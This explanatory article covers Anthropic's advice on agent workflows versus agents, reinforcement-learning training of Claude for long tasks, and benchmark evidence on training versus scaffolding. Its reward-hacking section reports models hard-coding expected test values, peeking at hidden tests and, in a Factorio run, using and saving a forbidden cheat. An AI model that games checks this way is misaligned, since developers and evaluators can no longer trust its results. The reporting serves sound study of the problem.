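# Anthropic on agentic training of Claude versus simple scaffolded workflows

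## What Anthropic advised in December 2024

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of large language models (LLMs), programs that read text and write replies. A model can summarise a letter in one reply, but repairing a fault in a large program takes many steps, each dependent on the ones before it. Other software therefore has to call the model repeatedly, give it files and run the commands it writes. Scaffolding is the engineers' term for everything around the model: the prompts, tools, memory, checks and the code that controls the order of events.

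When a model running within scaffolding finishes a long task, it may have learned to do that kind of work in training, or it may have relied on the scaffolding to guide it. Anthropic has taken public positions that seem to favour each explanation in turn. In December 2024 it told developers to use the simplest arrangement of model calls that works. In 2025 it released models that work through long coding tasks on their own, and its researchers gave training much of the credit.

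### One bug, fixed two ways

Django, a widely used Python toolkit for building websites, once had a bug that let usernames end in a line break. It checked each name against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes both the bug report and the fix.

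In a workflow, code written in advance, rather than the model, fixes the order of the model calls and tool uses. For the Django bug, a programmer might write three steps: ask the model which file holds the username check, ask it for a patch (a set of changed lines) to that file, then run the project's tests. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a fuller system on this plan. Their code shows the model the bug report and the project's file names and asks which files are likely to contain the bug. It then narrows the search to functions, and then to the lines to edit. The model writes several candidate patches, along with tests that try to reproduce the bug. The code runs the tests, ranks the patches and submits the best one. The system solved 96 of 300 bug-fixing tasks at about $0.70 per task, which beat every open-source agent of the time.

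In an agent, the model works in a loop, choosing each step and tool based on what the last step returned. Anthropic published an account of one such agent, which ran on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a single prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. To fix the Django bug, such an agent might look through the folders, write a short script that submits a bad username, run it to reproduce the bug, change the pattern and run the script again. If the bad username still gets through, the model can look elsewhere for the cause. The loop ends when the model decides it has finished or fills its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The model took 12 steps in Anthropic's worked example and more than 100 on some other tasks.

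The Django bug is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which was for some time the industry's usual test of coding agents. Each task gives the system a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the fix. As OpenAI explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the system has to write a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. The patch must make the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. OpenAI released this version because many tasks in the original benchmark were vague or unfairly graded. Developers screened a sample of 1,699 tasks and flagged problems that ruled out 68% of them.

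The benchmark is a poor measure of performance on long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps. Brand and Denain (2025) reported in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for around 90% of the repairs, and more than four hours for only three. A score also depends on both the model and its scaffolding. GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, and 59% of the 138 difficult problems it audited had faulty tests or descriptions.

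### The guidance itself

Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) after the company had worked with dozens of teams building products on language models. They group both designs under the name "agentic systems". In a workflow, the developer's code sets in advance the path that the model and its tools follow, while in an agent the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

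Their main recommendation is to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it measurably improves results. For many applications one model call is enough, provided that the developer supplies relevant documents and a few examples. Where one call falls short, Schluntz and Zhang describe five workflow patterns:

- Prompt chaining passes the output of one model call to the next, with optional checks in between, as when a company has the model write marketing copy and then translate it.
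- Routing sorts inputs and sends each to a specialised follow-up, so that a customer service desk can handle refund requests separately from technical questions.
- Parallelization runs several calls at once, either on separate parts of a task or on the same task for a vote, as when several prompts each look for security holes in one piece of code.
- Orchestrator-workers has a central model divide a task, delegate the parts to other model calls and combine the results, which suits coding products that change many files.
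- Evaluator-optimizer has one call write a draft and another criticise it, in a loop, which can bring out nuances in a literary translation.

The orchestrator pattern is close to the border between workflows and agents. Code sets the overall sequence (divide, delegate, combine), but the model decides what the subtasks are. Because a system can split decisions between code and the model in this way, the choice between a workflow and an agent is partly a matter of degree.

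Anthropic recommended agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or write out the path beforehand. The developer also needs some trust in the model's decisions, and should test the agent in a sealed-off environment and set limits such as a maximum number of steps. Zhang's (2025) conference talk, *How We Build Effective Agents*, turned this into a checklist. A task suits an agent if it is too ambiguous for a complete decision tree and valuable enough to justify the cost of exploration. The model must already be capable of the critical parts, and its errors should be low-stakes or easy to discover. Coding often meets the last condition because automated tests expose many mistakes.

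For those who do build agents, Schluntz and Zhang recommend keeping the design simple, making the agent's planning steps visible, and documenting and testing the tools thoroughly. The advice on tools came from building their agent for SWE-bench, when they spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it moved to another folder, so they changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

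### Cost, delay and control

Agents cost more because they explore. In his talk, Zhang gave the example of a high-volume customer support system with a budget of about $0.10 per task, which buys roughly 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Many successful runs of Anthropic's own coding agent used more than 100,000 tokens. A workflow for the common support questions would capture most of the value within the budget. Each extra model call also makes the user wait longer, in long workflows as well as in agents.

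Predictability is a clearer advantage of workflows. When code fixes the path, a developer knows roughly what each run will cost, can improve one step without disturbing the others, and can debug more easily. Xia and colleagues pointed out that an agent might take 30 or 40 turns over a single issue, which makes it very hard to find the turn where it went wrong. Schluntz and Zhang similarly warn that frameworks, the ready-made packages for building agents, can hide the actual prompts and responses under extra layers of code. They suggest that developers begin by calling the model directly.

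### Compounding errors

In a long run, mistakes also have more chances to occur and more time to do damage. Schluntz and Zhang mention the danger of compounding errors but don't quantify it. In the standard calculation, if a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets them all right with probability *p*ⁿ. A twenty-step task therefore succeeds about 12% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, and about 82% of the time when each step is 99% reliable.

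| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The same formula is also encouraging, because small gains in per-step accuracy make much longer tasks possible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that success falls to a chosen level *s* at a task length of approximately ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy on each step. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task about ten times longer.

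The calculation assumes that every step carries the same, independent risk of error and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption is safe. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped, so one error made the next more likely. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

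An agent can also recover from errors. If it reads test results, it can see that its patch has failed and try another. Anthropic reported that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and was less prone to repeating the same mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple probability model to show how much recovery could matter. It assumes a 3% chance at each step that an error enters, and a 5% chance at each step that an existing error ruins the run. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance at each step of clearing the error, about six in ten survive. The percentages are illustrative, but over a long run, noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. A workflow can recover too, but only where its programmer has added a check.

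In practice, agents often miss the chance to correct their errors. In a test reported in *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems that combine several agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover in general.

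Researchers disagree about what this means for real tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long their tasks take people. A constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person fitted the results well, which suggested to Ord that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar pattern over 10,664 runs, with a constant rate of decline fitting best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Ord has since concluded instead that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot show which view is right. If some tasks are harder than others, a constant failure rate within each task can produce the same overall curve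 as a falling one. The 12% and 82% figures are therefore best taken as a warning about unchecked steps, not as a prediction of how a particular agent will perform.

### Simple does not mean scripted

In the post, Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents for open-ended problems and name coding and customer support as two especially promising uses. They warn mainly against needless complexity, including frameworks that developers adopt without understanding the underlying code. Some readers nevertheless take the post as an argument against agents. Its emphasis encourages that reading, since most of it concerns workflows, as the developer Simon Willison remarked in a blog entry also titled *Building effective agents*.

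An agent can be the simpler design. Agentless needs separate prompts and code to find the bug, write patches and choose among them, while Anthropic's coding agent had one prompt, two tools and a loop. Anthropic said it aimed to give "as much control as possible to the language model itself" and to keep the scaffolding minimal. The agent solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, against a previous best of 45%. Anthropic was already building autonomous agents when it advised developers to keep things simple, and it saw no contradiction in doing both.

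Anthropic has since made light edits to the post. In a copy from April 2025, the routing example sends easy questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku and hard ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet "to optimize cost and speed". The current version of *Building effective agents* names Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, and gives the purpose as "best performance". The definitions, the five patterns, the tests for when to use an agent and the three principles are unchanged. Anthropic's later ebook, *Building Effective AI Agents*, also distinguishes workflows from agents, and puts more stress on agents' ability to recover from errors.

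### Advice to developers and decisions about training

The post is for developers who build with a model someone else trained. They can rewrite the prompt, add a tool, insert a check or change the order of the calls, but unlike Anthropic, they cannot change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a model rarely notices its own mistakes, a developer can add a test after each step, while Anthropic can also train the next model to notice them. *ReflectPO* takes the training approach, using examples of successful recovery in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

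So it can make sense for a developer to use three fixed calls for a task today and for Anthropic to train its next model to do that task without them. Schluntz and Zhang wrote that agents were coming into use as models got better at understanding complex inputs, planning, using tools reliably and recovering from errors. As those abilities improve, an agent becomes the sensible choice for more tasks, even if the advice stays the same.

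## The case for training: Douglas, Bricken and the Claude models of 2025

On 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude 4, two of its researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that reinforcement learning (RL) was turning language models into capable agents. Douglas works on scaling up RL, and Bricken studies what happens inside models. Douglas said the biggest change of the past year was that "RL in language models has finally worked".

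### How a model learns from passing tests

Douglas was referring to RL with verifiable rewards, in which an objective check decides the reward. Earlier RL on language models had mostly relied on people choosing the better of two answers. Douglas said that people are poor judges of correctness and can be swayed by an answer's length. A test that runs the code and checks the result does not have this bias.

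The Django username bug could serve as a training task:

1. The model attempts the repair several times. In each attempt it reads files, runs commands and edits code until it submits a patch.
2. Software runs the project's tests on each patch.
3. A patch that passes earns a reward of 1, and a patch that fails earns 0.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

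This is agentic training because the model takes many actions with tools before it gets a score. In a common version of the method, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to (*R* − *b*) ∇ log π. Here π is the probability that the model produces that attempt, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise π fastest. *R* is the attempt's reward, and *b* is the average reward over all the attempts. If two out of eight patches pass, *b* is 0.25, so *R* − *b* is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight fail, *R* − *b* is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from them.

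The weakness of this signal is that one number covers the whole attempt. Suppose an agent finds the right file at step 5 and breaks something else at step 90. The reward is 0, and the update discourages the good step along with the bad one. Over many attempts, good steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so the method still works, but it needs a lot of computation. Bricken contrasted RL, where the only signal may be whether the model won a chess game, with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and gets feedback on every token.

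Models also succeed less often at longer tasks, because errors compound. A model that almost never finishes a long task may never receive a reward to learn from.

Pretraining gets a model past this obstacle. Douglas said that in RL experiments from around 2017, scores stayed flat for a long time while systems learned the basics. Language models mostly skip that stage because they can already do some of the basic tasks. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for games such as chess and Go, didn't face the problem in the same form because one player's win always supplied a signal. Researchers disagree about whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, but Bricken thought greater reliability alone would also be valuable because real tasks offer so many possible actions.

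### Douglas's argument

Douglas did not set out a formal argument, but his remarks to Patel fit together as four premises:

1. RL can bring a model to expert level where the feedback is clean. Douglas thought only competitive programming and mathematics had shown this conclusively.
2. The intellectual difficulty of a task and the time it takes are separate axes. A model might solve a very hard contest problem and still fail at a routine job that takes all day.
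3. Models had climbed high on the first axis but were taking only the "first stumbling steps" on the second.
4. Training on longer tasks, with good feedback, would extend the second axis. Douglas expected the tasks to become much longer over the next year or two.

The first three describe the situation in May 2025. The argument depends on the fourth, which was a prediction, and Patel challenged it most. He asked whether longer tasks would require more computing for each piece of feedback and so slow progress. Bricken was sympathetic to the concern, but expected that models, like people, could practise the hard parts separately once they had learned the basics. Douglas conceded that some fields would stay slow, since a biology experiment has to wait for cells to grow. In other fields, he expected to make up the time by running many attempts in parallel.

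He also thought that a longer task can be easier to grade. For example, it is easier to check whether a finished website works than to judge whether one line of code is a good step towards it. He gave "make money on the internet" as an extreme case with a very clear measure of success, but warned that such a broad goal also left a model enormous room to do things nobody wanted.

Labs could also spend much more on RL. Patel recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put spending on RL at about $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for the base model. Douglas said it made sense to get the algorithm right before paying for a large run. He noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power for o3 as for o1.

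Patel also doubted whether skills learned on mathematics and code would carry over to different work. Douglas cited an OpenAI study in which models graded medical answers against criteria written by doctors. That is evidence that labs can build usable feedback for medicine, but not that skills transfer on their own. A better example of transfer was an agent Bricken had developed at Anthropic, which could find a flaw that colleagues had deliberately hidden in another model, although nobody had trained it for that job with RL. But this was one internal result, and Bricken admitted that the habit of backing out of a failed approach was not yet generalising very well.

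### Paying people or paying for computing

Patel suggested that if each skill needs its own practice material, training could mean a decade of working through sub-skills. Douglas treated this as a question of efficiency. Ideally, a model would get detailed feedback at every step, much as a school breaks homework into parts and marks each one, but no lab could afford to have doctoral students mark everything. The alternative was to reward only the final result and spend more on computing until the model reached it. Labs had to choose a mixture of the two, and the best mixture depended on the task and on how good the model's first guesses were.

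A graded version of the Django bug task might reward the model for finding the file, then reproducing the fault, then fixing it. Xia and colleagues wrote roughly these stages into Agentless. A developer who builds them into a workflow needs them on every run, but a lab that builds them into training can remove them once the model has learned the job. Douglas called such practice material "scaffolding", though he meant help during training, not the software around a finished model.

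Douglas said that in 2025 the balance favoured computing over human-produced training data. As rough evidence, he noted that Nvidia, which sells the chips, had far higher revenue than Scale AI, which sells the data. The comparison is a sensible indication of where the industry's money went, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's own mixture, which Douglas declined to discuss.

### Where Bricken saw it differently

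A year earlier, Douglas had said that agents lacked "extra nines of reliability", meaning the step from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. He now told Patel that this was probably the wrong diagnosis. Agents could handle very hard problems that were focused, but they struggled when they lacked context, when a change touched many files, or when they had to work out the task as they went along.

Bricken still thought the problem was reliability, but he also put more weight on the software and instructions around the model. He argued that people who scaffold or prompt a model well can get much more out of it than the average user assumes. One of his examples was a long prompt that told ChatGPT to weigh five hypotheses about where a photograph was taken, though he admitted he hadn't compared results with and without it. At Anthropic, he often couldn't hand Claude a job because it needed a graphics chip,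 or carefully limited permissions, that nobody had set up.

This was a difference of emphasis between colleagues, and the two diagnoses overlap, since an agent that lacks context will also be unreliable. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) attributed the growth in the length of tasks models could manage mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, which fits Bricken's account somewhat better. But their tasks are self-contained, so they would not reveal much about missing context.

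Douglas did not claim that training would make scaffolding unnecessary. Models could already keep written notes about a user's preferences, which the software then put back into the prompt. He called it an open question whether such notes would be enough, or whether a model would need new weights for each user, or some combination of the two. So far, he said, "we've only explored the first."

He also called himself "a bit of an end-to-end maxi" when Patel asked whether an agent that operates a computer would need a separate model to process images. He meant that he preferred one large model to two. He did not propose removing the tools, memory and checks around it.

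### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's announcements from 2025 fit Douglas's account but leave out most of the detail needed to test it. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, from February, Anthropic said it had "optimized somewhat less" for competition problems in mathematics and computer science and had shifted its focus to the tasks businesses bring to language models. The same announcement introduced Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company wanted to learn how developers used it to improve later models. It also reported that in early tests Claude Code had completed in one pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more.

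Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report published with the model, says the company used RL to teach Claude 3.7 "extended thinking", which means reasoning at length before answering. Anthropic did not train the Claude 3 family on users' prompts or the replies to them. For Claude 4 it did use data from users who had opted in, but it did not say whether any of that data came from Claude Code.

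The claims about Claude 4 were bolder. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4, the larger of the two new models, could work for several hours and through thousands of steps. The Japanese company Rakuten had reportedly let it restructure an open-source program on its own for seven hours. This is a customer's success story with no count of failed attempts, and running time is a poor measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent can also run for hours without making progress. Anthropic's claims also involved more than training, since it said Opus 4 was much better at keeping notes in "memory files", which it could do only if a developer gave it access to files.

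Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude 4 lists the sources of training data in general terms, then mentions pretraining, human feedback, training in character traits and training on a written set of principles. Willison (2025), in a blog note also titled *System Card*, called the description of the data "vague". Neither card gives the RL algorithm, the number and length of the practice tasks, or how much computing they took. Anthropic also did not publish a comparison between models trained with and without long tasks. Outsiders know that Anthropic used RL on coding tasks and that its models got better at long ones, but they have to rely largely on people who worked there for the claim that the two are connected.

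### Passing the tests without solving the task

The most informative disclosures about coding practice came from a failure called reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. A model might write code that returns the exact values a test expects, or change the test itself. Douglas told Patel that models sometimes look in stored files to find out what a hidden test contains.

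Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 sometimes did this in Claude Code, usually after several honest solutions had failed, and traced the behavior to RL training. User testing had missed it, but automated monitors detected it in training records, and Anthropic put partial fixes in place before release.

In one evaluation of this behaviour, Anthropic asked Claude to write a function that computes integrals, and deliberately included a test that expected about 0.15 where the correct value is about 0.84. Claude 3.7 wrote a correct function, but when the test failed, it added a special case that returned the wrong number. It did so even when the prompt told it not to hard-code answers and to report faulty tests. Without those instructions, Claude Opus 4 also added a special case, though it mentioned that the test looked wrong. With them, it kept its correct function and reported the faulty test.

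The measured rates, after a correction in September 2025, were as follows:

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems prone to hacking, judged by a monitor | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, no warning | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with a warning against hacking | 80% | 19% | 7% |
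| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Anthropic summarised this as an average fall of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic chose the problems in the first two rows because Claude 3.7 tended to hack them, so those rows probably overstate the new models' improvement. The hidden tests show a smaller improvement than the monitor does. On impossible tasks, both Claude 4 models still hacked about half the time unless the prompt warned them.

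A prompt is part of the scaffolding, but how well this warning worked depended on how Anthropic had trained the model. The same few sentences cut the rate for Opus 4 from 51% to 19% and made no useful difference to Claude 3.7. Between the two generations, Anthropic had improved its monitoring, closed loopholes in its practice tasks and made the instructions match the rewards more closely.

The problem continued into 2026. A summary page titled *Reward Hacking* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a later and much stronger model, hacked impossible coding problems at a rate of 37.5%, or 20% with a warning. Those were the lowest rates of any Claude model on that test, which must differ from the 2025 one, since Sonnet 4 had scored 7% there with a warning. This seriously complicates Douglas's argument, because longer tasks give a model more ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. The feedback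 therefore tends to become less clean on the tasks where the argument most depends on it.

### Did the forecast come true?

Douglas told Patel to hold him to a prediction that, between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would manage "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer", or about two hours of capable work without supervision. The second standard is much easier to meet.

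The closest thing to a test of the forecast is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 at around 50 minutes, and later OpenAI's o3 at around 110. In February 2026 METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, though it corrected a mistake in its calculations the next month. On 8 May, two weeks before Douglas's deadline, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

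Some of this growth could be an effect of the time-horizon scale. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much less impressive than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the growth since Claude 3.7 has been above 30 minutes, so this objection barely applies to it.

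On METR's tasks, agents passed the eight-hour mark by the deadline, but only at a 50% success rate, which would be too low for a person to keep a job. When METR required 80% success, its first estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about one hour. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean eight hours of a professional's normal work, because the people it times are new to each task, while most professionals know their projects well. This matters less for a junior engineer, who may also be new to the work. But METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do markedly worse when people judge the work as a whole.

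Reward hacking then made the measurements harder to interpret. In June 2026, according to Metavert, METR calculated three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but endorsed none of them, because the model had cheated on some tasks. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, leaving those runs out gave about 71, and counting it as success gave more than 270.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By this measure, Douglas was if anything too cautious.

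Results are weaker on less well-defined work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of employees. These results fit Douglas's remark that agents are good at work with a good feedback loop and struggle without one. They do not refute a forecast about junior engineers, because both employers were judging research more than programming.

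## Do the gains on long tasks come from training or scaffolding?

A fair test would change one thing at a time, running a new model in the old scaffolding and then the old model in new scaffolding. Anthropic's early scores on SWE-bench Verified come close to such a test. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, but the scores give a first idea of how large each effect is.

### Two kinds of gain on SWE-bench Verified

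Anthropic's two-tool agent solved 49% of the tasks with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with a similarly simple agent and 70.3% with a more elaborate setup on a subset of the tasks, as Towards AI reported.

The appendix to Anthropic's announcement, reprinted in Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red*, describes the heavier set-up. The software ran several attempts at each task in parallel and threw out any patch that broke the project's visible tests. A scoring model then ranked the remaining patches, and the software, which had no access to the hidden tests, submitted the highest-ranked one.

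The 62.3% figure covers all 500 tasks, while the 70.3% figure covers only 489. Anthropic left 11 tasks out of the second figure because even the correct fix failed on its own systems, but counted them as failures in the first. On the same 489 tasks, the simple agent scored 63.7%, which is the right figure to compare with 70.3%.

| What changed | Tasks | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
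| Model, from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 | 500 | 49% | 62.3% | 13.3 points |
| Scaffolding around Claude 3.7 | 489 | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 points |

The new model therefore produced roughly twice the gain of the added scaffolding. Neither row is a perfect comparison, because Claude 3.7's simple agent had a third tool, for writing down plans, and the heavier set-up used more computing and a second model as well as more software. Other developers also dropped tasks that would not run. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, so small differences between companies mean little.

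### Taking a harness apart

In March 2026 Anthropic published a staff member's account of building a harness for long coding jobs and then removing parts of it. The harness had three agents: a planner that expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator that wrote the program, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program as a user would and reported faults. At first the generator worked in "sprints", building one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on how to check that the feature was finished.

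An earlier harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as its context window filled. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, did not fix this, so the harness had to clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with written handover notes. These resets added complexity, cost and delay. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not have this problem, so the author dropped the resets and relied on compaction.

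The author first tried to simplify the rest by cutting many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The author then removed one component at a time, starting with the sprints. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work, and the new model could build for more than two hours without them.

The planner stayed because without it the generator began coding at once and produced a program with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but checked the work at the end of a build instead of after every sprint. It still caught real faults on harder tasks, but was a waste of money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably. It had needed several rounds of tuning because early versions would find a real problem and then approve the work anyway.

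In the first of two trial projects, the author asked Opus 4.5 for a program for making retro video games, once with a single agent and once with the full harness. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent produced editors that looked reasonable, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. With the harness, the planner turned the one-sentence request into a plan for 16 features over ten sprints, and the author could play the resulting game. It still had faults, including a wall too high to jump over.

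In the second project, Opus 4.6 used the simplified harness to build a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button captured no sound. The finished program was far from professional, but the author could use its built-in agent to compose and mix a short piece.

These were single runs, and their author also judged the results. The game comparison was uneven too, because a single agent with 20 times the budget could have made many more attempts or tested its work for much longer. We also can't tell how Opus 4.5 would have performed if only the sprints had been removed, because the model changed partway through. The account is good evidence that one experienced developer needed less scaffolding with each new model, but not of how much less.

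### Newer models in the same set-up

In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Lance Martin, who works on the company's developer platform, gives figures for the same trend. They come from BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find information on the web, and a related test called BrowseComp-Plus.

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, with compaction | BrowseComp | 43% | 68% |
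| Model, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with compaction | BrowseComp | 68% | 84% |
| Opus 4.6 gains the ability to filter its tools' output | BrowseComp | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 gains a folder for notes | BrowseComp-Plus | 60.4% | 67.2% |

Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of the size of its compaction budget. The two later models scored much higher in the same set-up, which Martin attributes to better choices about what to keep.

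The same was true in the game *Pokémon*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Opus 4.6 could both save notes, but only Opus 4.6 wrote notes that were much use. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got no further than the second town. It had filled 31 files with notes, and two of them, both on caterpillar Pokémon, were nearly identical. By the same point, Opus 4.6 had written 10 organised files and won three gym badges. One of its files held lessons from its own failures, such as to defeat a certain opponent before it could put the player's Pokémon to sleep.

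In the lower half of the table, letting Opus 4.6 filter its tools' output raised its score by 16.3 points, about as much as upgrading from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 did. Previously, every search result went straight into the context window. With filtering, Claude could write code to pick out the relevant parts. This gain comes from scaffolding, but it depends on the model writing good code, so it is partly due to training as well.

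All these comparisons between models are confounded because successive Claude models can differ in size, pretraining data and human feedback as well as in agentic training. The jump from 43% to 68% is especially hard to interpret because it also involves a switch from the Sonnet line to the larger Opus line. The results show that scaffolding becomes outdated, but not that RL is the cause.

### Does scaffolding still help the models of 2026?

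Scaffolding can sometimes determine whether a job gets done. In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 build a social-media server similar to Mastodon with a context budget of 100,000 tokens. Whether the build finished depended on when compaction happened. Claude Code ends a session if the context refills right after compaction three times in a row. Wang and Akella's own harness lets the agent set its own rules of this kind, and a program checks each rule before it takes effect. They ran each set-up only once, and their budget was half the context window that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in 2024. A larger budget might have avoided the problem on this task, though a longer task could bring it back.

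*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the company Prime Intellect, describes a harness that gives the model a persistent Python session in which it can store information, run programs and start other agents. The paper reports the largest gain, from 30% to 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. The best score came from Claude Opus 5, and the three runs scored 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5%, so luck does not explain the result.

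But the 65-point rise does not measure what the harness added. Karten and colleagues took their comparison scores from published results because their own runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had scored lower than the official ones. They say the comparison does not isolate a causal effect of the harness.

Their tests of the same model in two harnesses are more useful, and the differences are much smaller. On nine long-context tasks, Opus 5 did better with Prime Agent on six and with Claude Code on three. Eight of the nine gaps were five points or less, and the other was on a reasoning test, where Prime Agent led by 72.2% to 55.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also split six to three between Prime Agent and Codex, with every gap under five points. Karten and colleagues give no margins of error, so many of these gaps could be noise. In a separate contest to speed up the training of a small language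 model, the harness made little difference to the final results.

GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, gained far more. Its score on one long-context test rose from 42% with a harness called Pi-mono to 70% with Prime Agent, and on another from 55.6% to 87.4%. Prime Intellect suggests the gains differ because many leading models are trained around a particular harness. Prime Agent had its largest advantage over Pi-mono, the one harness not paired with a model trained around it. If so, training can make a model good at using its own scaffolding, and it would be misleading to credit the result to training or scaffolding alone. Pi-mono may also be poorly suited to these tasks.

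Scaffolding that preserves what a model learns can also preserve reward hacking. In Prime Agent, one agent playing the factory game *Factorio* found a command that put resources directly into its machines, used it despite regular reminders not to cheat, and stored the trick as a reusable skill.

Figures from Ramp, a business-software company, suggest that harnesses matter less, at least for some models. Ramp gave coding agents the same tasks in their own harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a command line. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) picked out the models that lost the most and the least from switching to the generic harness, and added each model's score on an index of general ability.

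| Model | Ability index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
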